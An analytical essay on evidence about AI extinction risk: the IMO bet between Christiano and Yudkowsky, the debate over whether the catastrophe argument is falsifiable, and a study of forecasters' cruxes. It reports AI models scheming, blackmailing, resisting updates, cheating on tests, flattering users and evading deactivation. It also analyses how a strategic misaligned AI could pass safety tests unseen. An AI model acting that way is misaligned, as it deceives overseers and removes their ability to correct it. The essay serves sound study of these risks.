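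In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's olympiad problems, one point short of gold, after working on some problems for up to three days. They solved problem 6, which only five contestants had solved. But under the bet's rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and the systems had failed to solve problem 3.

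On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems, for 35 points, exactly the cutoff for gold. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, and three former medallists graded them. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model, which the contest's own coordinators had graded. Neither model solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem about covering a grid with tiles. Yudkowsky therefore won on the main forecast, but Christiano had been right to doubt that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

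In 2022, a commenter on Christiano's post who had served on the jury of a similar contest described nearly this outcome. He wrote that in a year like 2015 a machine might score 35 while being nowhere near able to solve the combinatorics problem at the end. However, he was thinking of specialised solvers, and the 2025 results came from general language models.

A question on the prediction site Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve to yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged success. After OpenAI's announcement, one reader thought the result did not yet meet the bet's standards, and another thought it met Yudkowsky's original wording, which required only the technical capability. The market later resolved to yes, and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

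### What one bit amounts to

Christiano had worked out the credit beforehand. If someone had trusted the two men equally, the gold medal should change the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

which takes Yudkowsky's share from 50% to 67%. Without a gold medal, the odds would have changed by 0.84/0.92, or about 0.91. That is a fall of about 9%, and it would have left Yudkowsky's share at 48%. A doubling of the odds is one bit of evidence, and the miss would have been worth about an eighth of a bit to Christiano.

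The size of Yudkowsky's credit depends a good deal on accidents. If Christiano had kept his earlier estimate of 4%, Yudkowsky would have won two bits. He won only one because Christiano changed the estimate after looking up old exams and medal cutoffs, from which he learned little about how AI develops.

A more detailed forecast would also have changed the result. During the original exchange, Christiano suggested a side bet on whether an AI that won gold would solve all six problems. He gave this a 20% chance and guessed that Yudkowsky, who expected AI to move quickly past human level, might say 50%. Yudkowsky did not adopt that number. If he had, the failure on problem 6 would have multiplied the odds on his view by 0.5/0.8, and the gold medal and the failure together would have raised them by a factor of 1.25, about a third of a bit.

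One commenter thought that even the factor of 2 was far too strong for observers to use, since neither man had studied the question carefully, and suggested something like 1.05. Christiano basically agreed and moved his remark about doubling Yudkowsky's weight to a footnote. He had wanted a larger set of bets. With eight independent questions, each given 4% by Christiano and 12% by Yudkowsky, the odds in Christiano's favour would double if none of the events happened. If exactly one happened, the odds in Yudkowsky's favour would rise by a factor of about 1.6.

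### Which link the result tested

Christiano wrote in advance how a gold medal would change his beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might go from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds. His probability of a sudden, or "hard", takeoff might go from 30% to 50%. He considered a gold medal 8% likely overall, so the second change implies that he thought it about 13% likely if takeoff would be hard and a little under 6% likely if not.

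This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his post, where he said that the forecast tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate. He wrote that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded areas, because theorem proving had received so little investment. His theory allows rapid gains in neglected fields, so an early gold medal does not contradict it. Progress was certainly quick, given that OpenAI's best theorem prover had solved two olympiad problems in early 2022. But it was also fairly gradual by Yudkowsky's standards, with AI narrowly missing gold in 2024 and barely reaching it in 2025.

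The evidence about timing, part of link 1, is stronger. AI reached gold much earlier than Christiano thought likely, and earlier than 2039, the Metaculus median in 2021. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament also thought gold was unlikely by 2025. After the market resolved, one commenter admitted losing track of which models had produced the disagreement, and recalled that people used to conflate slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. The olympiad result is mainly evidence against slow timelines.

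Like other evidence about timing, the result has little bearing on extinction. Christiano and Yudkowsky had both expected similar methods to work for theorem proving, and neither thought that link 2 settled the question of extinction. Christiano called the alignment problem nearly independent of takeoff speed. Yudkowsky described a future in which AI first doubled the world economy over four years, as Christiano predicted, and concluded that everyone would still die. According to Cotra, Carl Shulman, who argued for gradual progress in the same conversations, thought catastrophe more likely than Christiano did.

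Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 40% chance after a hard takeoff and 25% otherwise. If they adopt Christiano's full change in the probability of hard takeoff, from 30% to 50%, their probability of catastrophe rises from 29.5% to 32.5%. If they instead multiply the odds of hard takeoff by 1.05, their probability of catastrophe rises by less than 0.2 percentage points.

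## The dispute over whether the extinction argument can be falsified

Yudkowsky's win in the olympiad bet hardly bears on whether AI will kill everyone, and some critics doubt that anything short of extinction could test that claim. Matthew Barnett made this complaint in a 2024 public comment on MIRI's new communications strategy. He understood several people at MIRI to put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while his own figure was below 20%. He argued that anyone whose model of the world supports such sweeping and confident claims should almost certainly be able to draw new predictions from it about the time before the catastrophe, which other people could use to check the model. MIRI's researchers rarely offered such predictions, so their theories looked unfalsifiable to him.

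Barnett agreed that superintelligence is physically possible and could be dangerous, and he did not object to people who claimed no more than that. He wanted predictions only from those who put the chance of catastrophe above 80%.

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, also argue in their November 2025 essay against the book that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make models this capable behave in a friendly way. They say that whenever awkward evidence turned up, the pair replied that their theory had always allowed for it.

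Two of the essay's complaints are hard to reconcile. One is that the theory predicts nothing before the catastrophe. The other is that it most naturally predicts that people would by now have caught AIs plotting to kill everyone, since millions of people use them daily in situations their training never covered. A theory that makes that prediction can be falsified, and on the critics' account it has been. The complaints are consistent only as a description of how the theory's defenders respond when a natural prediction fails, which is to add a premise that explains why the theory never implied it. The replies to Barnett mostly add such premises, and some of the premises are good.

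### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky's answer, in Barnett's paraphrase, is that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. A version of this answer opens Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes a passage about a reader who buys a lottery ticket. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how the reader will choose the numbers or what the draw will produce, but they can say with great confidence that the ticket will lose. *Book Review* reproduces another passage, which describes a second kind of fairly easy prediction that starts from noticing that the laws of physics seem to allow something. The date is hard to predict, and in the book's online supplement they see a strong chance that nobody will know it until it is too late for governments to act.

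Barnett called this a cop-out, because near events are usually easier to forecast than distant ones. Others in the discussion offered exceptions. Anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human, even though nobody can predict its moves. Chemists find the final state of a reaction easier to predict than the unstable states along the way. Climate scientists can say something about the climate in 2100, though nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. An atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, about one in a billion billion.

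The atom is a sound example, but it also shows why the reply is incomplete. The half-life that makes the atom's eventual decay so certain also implies how likely it is to decay sooner. Of a thousand such atoms, about 750 should decay within two minutes. A single atom has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting ten minutes, so an observer who sees it last that long should start to doubt the half-life. Another participant made the same point about climate. A forecast for 2100 doesn't include next week's rain, but it almost always comes with figures for 2040 and 2070, and would be suspicious without them. Likewise, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month, even without knowing its colour.

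A defender replied that the path to an outcome can be harder to predict than the outcome itself. Suppose scientists expect the Gulf Stream to collapse by 2095, most likely around 2050. They can be over 95% sure that it will have stopped by 2100 but only about 60% sure that it will still be flowing in 2040. The defender is right about this, but 60% is still a forecast, and whoever gives it can usually say which measurements before 2040 would change it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't have to give dates and details, but they still have to say what their theory in particular makes more likely along the way.

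Someone also has to argue that an equilibrium exists. Barnett accepted the chemical example because chemists have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to think that reactions settle. He had seen no comparable argument that AI development leads to one end state almost regardless of how people go about it, or that everyone is dead in that state. He also questioned the chess example, asking why only one side can win, why all the humans are on one side and all the AIs on the other, whether the AI wants to win, and whether winning means killing everyone or just getting more resources. The rules and the programmers settle these matters in chess, but for AI they are links 3 to 5 of the theory, so the analogy assumes much of what it should support.

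The lottery is a better analogy because it doesn't need an opponent, but it does need a fair draw. A ticket almost certainly loses because there are millions of equally likely results. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues similarly that most goals which could make an AI enjoy acting friendly would turn out badly if the AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues respond with the example of a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Most conceivable goals that involve sharing cookies aren't generous, and one of them is to poison everybody, but nobody suspects that without specific evidence. Counting possible motives is of little use without knowing how likely each one is. We know a great deal about the likely motives of co-workers, but for AI the likelihoods depend on how strongly training favours the goals that developers intend, which is the question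 behind link 4.

### Two theories that agree until the end

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, a scenario with specific dates, asked Barnett whether he would make the same complaint about him. Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had published detailed forecasts. After the two talked in person, Kokotajlo posted a different defence, arguing that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. In his view, calling the catastrophe theory unfalsifiable can only mean that it makes the same predictions as some rival, which makes the rival equally unfalsifiable. If their predictions are the same until time T, that is unfortunate for everyone, but it is no reason to prefer the rival.

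This is correct as a statement about odds. Until T, someone who starts at 80% stays there, and so does someone who starts at 20%, so the disagreement is entirely about the starting probability. Barnett based his on the record of technological progress, and another participant asked him what law of nature prevents something that hasn't caused doom yet from causing it tomorrow. No law does, but a long record is a sensible basis for a starting probability, and people who use it need a reason to change their estimate, though that reason need not be an experiment. When the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that logical arguments are still evidence, particularly if there are good grounds to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems.

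Kokotajlo thought falsifiability was still useful for judging people. Fortune tellers and pundits avoid predicting anything their listeners don't already expect. He did not think MIRI did this, and he rated it above the average intellectual, though below some others who worked on AI risk. He was also annoyed that, by his account, everyone else had denied both of MIRI's claims, that human-level AI was coming and that it would kill everyone. When the first claim began to look right, these critics conceded it and called the second unfalsifiable. MIRI deserves credit for the first claim, but that credit doesn't carry over to the second. Another participant gave an example from physics, where those who expected the Higgs boson were right but those who expected supersymmetry to explain its mass were wrong.

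One reader disputed the symmetry, arguing that if Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the theory that he never will, but if he didn't, the theory that he will return someday would survive. Kokotajlo answered that anyone who expects a return must give some probability to tomorrow, so each day without one is slight evidence against it. Similarly, suppose someone thinks that AI will certainly kill everyone within thirty years, with every year equally likely. If that view starts at 50% and the only alternative is that it never happens, ten quiet years lower its probability to 40%. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, claim that everyone dies *if* somebody builds superintelligence. Quiet years before anybody builds it are evidence only against a timetable, which Yudkowsky and Soares have not given.

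A more serious objection is that two theories may both allow what happens without making it equally likely. Imagine four results of training a chatbot on human feedback. It might do what users mean, follow instructions too literally, be openly hostile, or be too erratic to use. A critic's theory of training gives the first result 70% and the others 10% each. A believer who holds that anything can happen before the end gives each of them 25%. If the chatbot does what users mean, the likelihood ratio is

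0.25 / 0.70 = 0.36

and the believer's theory falls from 50% to 26%. If any of the other results occurs, the ratio is 2.5 and the theory rises to 71%. The permissive theory was never refuted and never could have been, but it lost ground to a theory that committed itself and was right.

One defender compared this objection to marking down a theory of Go because it predicts chess moves badly. On this view, the catastrophe theory is about what happens after AI becomes extremely capable. For the years before that, a believer can borrow the best available theory of machine learning, including its 70%, which brings the ratio back to 1. Another defender said he expected AI to look great until it exploded, which commits him to predicting good results until then. He added that if people were still alive in twenty or thirty years, that would count against his view.

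Borrowing is fair for the parts of the theory that concern only later systems, such as who would win a conflict, but much less fair for link 4. Yudkowsky and Soares say that training by methods like today's produces goals that nobody intended. If the process behind the eventual disaster is already at work, the theory should yield its own predictions about what that process produces, and some of them should differ from the critics'.

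### The gap between before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect the early results to mislead. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they say the central difficulty in aligning a superintelligence is the gap between the time before AI is able to kill everyone and the time after. Before the gap, AI is also too weak to resist people who want to change its goals. After it, AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal." Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it.

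If this is right, good behaviour today is weaker evidence than it looks, even if no AI is deceiving anyone. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares returned to the comparison with evolution, stressing that the mismatch between what people liked to eat and what was good for them stayed small until technology produced Oreos and Doritos. Likewise, an AI could be sincerely helpful now and still want something else once it has more options.

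Strategic good behaviour makes the extinction argument even harder to test. S.K., who published a line-by-line reply to the 2025 essay, points out that no known model could survive without people or take over, so a model that tried would gain nothing. The most advanced models also probably know when someone is testing them. A hostile AI that understood its position would behave well and wait, so its behaviour would look the same as a friendly AI's.

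A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that a well-aligned AI passes every safety test, that a strategic misaligned AI also passes every test, and that a clumsy misaligned AI passes each one with a probability of 60%. Let *s* be the chance that an AI is strategic if it is misaligned. After *n* independent passes, the likelihood ratio for misalignment is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.6ⁿ

With *s* at 50%, one pass gives a ratio of 0.8 and ten give about 0.5, but no number of passes takes it below 0.5, so someone who began at even odds can never get the probability of misalignment below 33%. With *s* at 5%, enough passes bring that probability down to about 5%. Early chatbots were poor strategists, so their good behaviour was decent evidence about them. As models become more capable, *s* rises, so the tests are least informative about the most capable systems, which are the ones people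 most need to know about.

But the premise also makes bad test results less likely, because a strategic AI that passes every test doesn't blackmail anybody during one. On the same figures, a believer with *s* at 50% should expect a misaligned model to fail a given test 20% of the time, and a believer with *s* at 95% should expect it to fail only 2% of the time. So the more someone relies on concealment to explain good results, the less they can claim to have expected bad ones.

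Barnett and colleagues reject the idea of a sharp gap between an AI that can do nothing and one that can conquer the world. They see a long continuum and place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because nobody could easily shut the company down but it could not easily wipe out humanity either. They expect AIs to reach a similar position, able to resist control in some circumstances and not in others, and think people will be able to correct them then. Most technologies, they argue, develop in steps, and people made cars and planes safer by using them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. They credit the same process with making OpenAI's models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

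Yudkowsky and Soares had replied to a similar objection with a story about people who try to enslave young dragons. In the story, how slowly the dragons grow makes little difference, because once mature they will act together and roast their owners. The critics answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. Microsoft isn't a much better guide, since it can act only through employees who would object to wiping out humanity. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum preferred the example of early humans, who were cleverer than other species for a long time before a further jump in intelligence let them dominate fairly suddenly.

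Smooth progress does not remove the gap, because there is still a first moment at which an attempt would succeed. But it may provide a period in which some AIs try too early and fail visibly. That is likely if there are many AIs and some are impatient or bad at judging their chances, and unlikely if they all wait. The critics' hope therefore implies two predictions, that failed attempts will come well before any successful one and that fixing their causes will also work on more capable models. S.K. doubts the second and cites *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which developers improve their models step by step and miss the misalignment because they can't read the models' reasoning. Because the scenario is fictional, it shows only how correction could fail.

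Another participant in the 2024 discussion gave a more technical reason why the theory might be true but hard to test. He considered the claim that almost any goal leads to human extinction if a sufficiently powerful AI pursues it hard enough. The small simulated worlds in which researchers could test this usually contain no humans and no resources worth seizing, or so few ways for a simulated human to die that the programmer can penalise all of them. The claim would therefore be false in every world simple enough to study, even if it were true in ours. He concluded that people should neither lower nor raise their estimate of the risk because nobody can run the experiment.

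At its most extreme, this view holds that current AIs provide almost no data about later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to saying so in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that lessons from language models might stop applying when AIs begin to modify themselves or build other AIs, or earlier if a new algorithm produces a very different kind of system. Either could happen, but the suggestion is in tension with the claim that methods like today's will produce lethal goals, because the case for that claim relies on what today's methods have produced so far.

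### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares do in fact offer evidence from before the gap. The supplement's full list in support of "alien drives" has six items:

1. An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed, blackmailed and tried to write malware that could spread by itself.
2. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic built, nine out of ten models from several companies were willing, or acted as if they were willing, to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
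3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated in places that were harder to spot.
4. Grok, the model made by xAI, turned wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler."
5. ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
6. Chatbots drove some users into delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues consider all of this behaviour distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a real person. They also consider it rare in both chatbots and people, and conclude that a theory of "human drives" explains the list better. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour making humans more intelligent, should therefore accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

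Several items are weaker evidence about drives of either kind than both sides suggest. The cheating would have surprised few specialists. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum traced similar behaviour to a 1998 paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot that earned rewards for staying on a track drove forward along a straight stretch and then reversed back along it. Anyone who knew of these cases would expect a model that earns rewards for passing tests to cheat on some of them.

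The blackmail may have a human source, though not quite the one the critics have in mind. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), Anthropic now attributes it mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If so, the model was copying a human idea of an alien mind. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results vivid enough to make the risk feel real. An experiment built for that purpose can show that a behaviour is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is.

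S.K. supports the alien side with an example missing from the list. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit, and two Claude models also showed an interest in spirals. People have struggled to explain this. It is a better example than most of the six, although spirals and cosmic bliss do appear in human spiritual writing. S.K. observes that the prompt that reportedly triggered Grok's behavior only told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could back up. Almost no human given that instruction would start calling themselves MechaHitler.

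The supplement contains further cases that fit the view that AIs have alien drives. Two models left to talk to each other drift into gibberish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing Minecraft, kept walling other players into a small box to protect them. GPT-5 wrote dreadful prose that other models judged delightful. Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on the fact that chatbots will explain, when asked, that feeding a person's delusions is harmful, and then do it anyway. This shows that knowing what is right isn't enough to make an AI do it, but it does little to distinguish alien drives from human ones, because people also do things they know to be wrong.

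The two readings disagree about how well people can predict a model's behaviour from its training, so evidence on that question could help separate them. More bad behaviour won't, since both allow for it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict." Barnett and colleagues expect behaviour to follow closely and predictably from training, because training adjusts every number in the network, whereas evolution could only adjust genes. They compare this to raising a child in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral, who they say will reliably grow up to agree. A reader on the forum objected that developers don't have such fine control, because they choose a fairly simple scoring rule, largely by intuition, and see what comes out.

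Researchers could test this by describing a model's training data and scoring rules to forecasters and asking how it will behave in unusual conditions, such as a day of conversation with a copy of itself. If the drives are human-like, forecasters who know people well should predict its behavior almost as well as they would that of a person with a similar upbringing. If the drives are alien, the forecasts should fail, and more training shouldn't make the surprises rarer. For the prose, researchers could train a model to please other models and have people judge its writing without knowing how it was produced. The writing should stay tolerable to people if the model's tastes are human-like, and get worse with more training if they are alien. For the blackmail, developers could remove the stories about evil AI from the training text. If a model still protects itself whenever that would help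 it finish a task, the stories are not the main cause.

One existing comparison suggests a third explanation, that training on users' approval produces more flattery than other training does. S.K. cites tests by Tim Hua from August 2025 in which Kimi K2 was the model least likely to encourage delusions. Its later training used tasks with checkable answers and self-criticism rather than users' approval. Kimi K2 was also the least sycophantic model on a separate benchmark, though that result is weaker because Kimi was part of the testing setup. If the explanation is right, developers largely get what they reward. That would support the critics' claim that training is predictable, but also Yudkowsky and Soares's point that what developers reward is not the same as what they want.

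Whether AIs have "alien" drives matters less to the danger than the dispute over the word suggests. S.K. remarks that if AIs had human drives, aligning them might be no easier than stopping Germans from embracing Nazism. A reader on the forum called "alien" a red herring, since a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be disastrous. Another replied, correctly, that Yudkowsky and Soares rest their own argument on alien preferences. Evidence for human-like drives would therefore damage their version of the theory, but such drives would not make a superintelligence safe.

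### What would change a believer's mind

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that strange, high-pressure situations reveal what an AI will pursue once it has matured. They stress that no company has stopped jailbreaking, in which users find odd prompts that make a model break its rules. By that standard, a model that stayed decent whatever people typed should count against their argument. Barnett and colleagues reject such tests because they see no reason to expect a superintelligence to face inputs chosen to trip it up. Grok's case weakens their objection, since the prompt came from an xAI employee and was not a jailbreak.

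Yudkowsky would not change his view much if AI companies stopped their models from inducing psychosis. S.K. quotes him as saying that there is a decent chance the companies will eventually get the problem under control, using patches that push the weirdness further from view. He may be right, but if the psychosis is evidence that AIs have alien drives, its disappearance must be some evidence that they don't.

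Other people who share much of the theory have answered more directly. One, who doubted that language models were generally intelligent, described what would be significant evidence against his view. Given an ordinary software project, a model would have to notice that the project needed mathematics nobody had worked out, derive the new theory in several layers, check it, and finish a working program. Models would have to do this often and in most fields, while remaining as safe as chatbots. This is a real test, though he was unhappy that he could offer only such a demanding one.

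Another discussion concerned training models on human ratings of their answers, the method behind much of chatbots' good behaviour. A critic asked believers in the extinction argument to imagine that this method kept working up to AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. A defender agreed that people would then probably be fine, but he expected the method to fail earlier, in opaque systems that act very independently and understand their own situation. He did not expect the failure to look like a chatbot taking requests too literally. The critic thought believers should already be becoming somewhat more optimistic, since each more capable model that stays well behaved rules out one point at which the method could have failed. The defender replied that he had hardly changed his mind, because things had gone almost exactly as he expected.

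## A study of which events by 2030 would change forecasters' minds

That defender expected the method to fail at some point before AI matched von Neumann, but he gave no probabilities. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to say which events by 2030 would change their minds about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, how likely each event was, and what they would believe if it happened. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

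The researchers call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's belief about a larger question. They ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds.

### Two groups that hardly moved

Eleven of the participants were sceptics, who had each put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and generalists in that tournament failed to persuade each other. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a documented record of high accuracy on short-run questions, and two were specialists. The other eleven participants, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers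 and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The institute expected each of them to put the risk above 10%, and it found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Because the institute picked people who disagreed, the gap between the groups does not show how opinion divides among experts in general.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with somebody from the other side. Together with the institute's staff they produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The staff turned 33 of these into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each. Participants also spent about an hour on each of four questions.

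The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which either world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is narrow. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the focus on extinction confusing, because they thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI. But the definition suits the catastrophe theory fairly well, since that theory predicts that everyone dies. The definition also doesn't explain most of the gap between the concerned and sceptical forecasters. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the concerned median was 32% and the sceptical median was 1%.

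During the study, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave policy responses to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and regulators and the public were starting to react, so much of the small convergence came from the news rather than the debate.

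Such stubbornness is common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried the method and asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% called it complicated. Misunderstanding explains little of the stubbornness among the forecasters. In a survey at the end of their study, each group listed the other side's best arguments much as that side did. The concerned group knew that sceptics thought it very hard to kill literally everyone, and the sceptics knew that the concerned group expected instrumental convergence, link 5 of the catastrophe theory.

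### How much an answer is worth

The institute ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their probability for the larger question. A question scores high if the person is unsure of the answer and learning it would change that probability a lot.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happens she will raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen follows from these figures by conservation of expected evidence:

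0.20 = 0.35 × 0.28 + 0.65 × *x*

which makes *x* 15.7%. The institute worked out this second estimate for its participants in the same way, instead of asking for it.

The next step is to measure the size of each change. If someone moves from a probability *p* to a new one *q*, a standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

It has a practical meaning. Some forecasting contests score people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, and the divergence is how many points a person who now believes *q* would expect to lose by continuing to announce *p*. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's rise to 28% measures 0.00797 and her fall to 15.7% measures 0.00267. Weighting each by its chance gives the VOI:

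0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

This matches the published value. The number is hard to interpret by itself, so the institute compares it with the value of a perfect oracle that would tell Alice whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance, the oracle would be worth 0.217, so Alice's question is worth 2.08% of that maximum. The same formula gives the maximums that Rosenberg and colleagues publish for a typical member of each group, about 0.0034 for someone at 0.1% and 0.24 for someone at 25%.

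The answer to Alice's question would, on average, remove only two per cent of the uncertainty about whether a catastrophe is coming, but that makes the question about as useful as the concerned group's better ones. Her figures imply that AI would show this behaviour with probability 49% if a catastrophe is coming and 31.5% if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

The institute chose a logarithmic measure because it thought that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%. The formula only partly reflects that view, since it still gives the second change almost nine times the weight of the first, compared with 900 times if the differences were simply squared. The first change gets more weight, by a factor of about six, only when each VOI is taken as a share of the forecaster's maximum. Comparisons between the two groups therefore depend heavily on whether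 one uses raw VOI or the share.

### Which questions scored well

The table gives some of the questions with each group's median answers. The medians in a row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Share of maximum VOI, concerned | Share of maximum VOI, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
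| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| A solution to alignment that most careful thinkers accept in principle | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
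| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence | 65% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

There were so few participants that chance could explain much of the ranking, although several of the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top when the institute allowed for this. Concerned participants would learn most from news about alignment, while sceptics cared more about whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everyone and whether AI would be caught seeking power. The answers to many of the questions would therefore change minds in one group but not the other.

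Christiano and Yudkowsky had spent much of their search for a bet on economic growth, but a question about whether US growth would reach 4% had no value for the median member of either group. Many participants saw no clear connection with AI risk, and some pointed out that the country had grown that fast in the late 1990s. A question about whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 had 8.93% of the maximum value for the median concerned participant, more than any question about 2030. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. It could suggest that very useful AI will soon be dangerous, or that people who can get that much work out of AI must have it under control.

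Questions about capability milestones were not much more informative. One about AI solving novel mathematical problems had no value for the median sceptic and 0.29% of the maximum value for the median concerned participant. This fits the result of the olympiad bet, which was also very little evidence about extinction.

Medians somewhat understate how informative the questions were, because different people found different questions most informative. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each person's best question, the median share rose to 5.29% for the concerned group and 9.53% for the sceptics. For someone who starts at 25%, a question would reach 5.29% if it had a 20% chance of a yes, which would lower their estimate to about 6%, and an 80% chance of a no, which would raise it to about 30%.

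### The question about evaluators

A question can inform two people without bringing their forecasts closer together, so the institute also calculated the value of discrimination (VOD). VOD compares how much two people disagree now with how much they should expect to disagree once they know the answer. It measures disagreement as the gain in logarithmic score each would get from adopting the other's probability, if the other is right. If VOD is positive, they should expect the answer to bring them closer.

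The institute worked this out for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can devise effective strategies for replicating on their own, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants answered the question twice, once in ten minutes and once, with slightly different wording, in an hour. One of the two versions was the most convergent question about 2030 for 49 of the pairs, while the next best question came first for seven. Laboratory tests and the intrusion by AI agents into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 have since begun to provide evidence on the question.

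Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

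To weight the two possible gaps, the institute uses a single probability for the event, 22.17%, which it gets from the geometric mean of the pair's odds. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the pair should expect a gap of 21.48 points, 1.22 points or 5.35% less than today's. Weighting the two gaps directly narrows the gap slightly less, to about 21.7 points. The published 21.48 appears to come from applying 5.35%, the fall on the logarithmic measure, to the original gap. By either calculation, the best shared question that 22 people could find in eight weeks would close about a twentieth of the disagreement between a typical pair.

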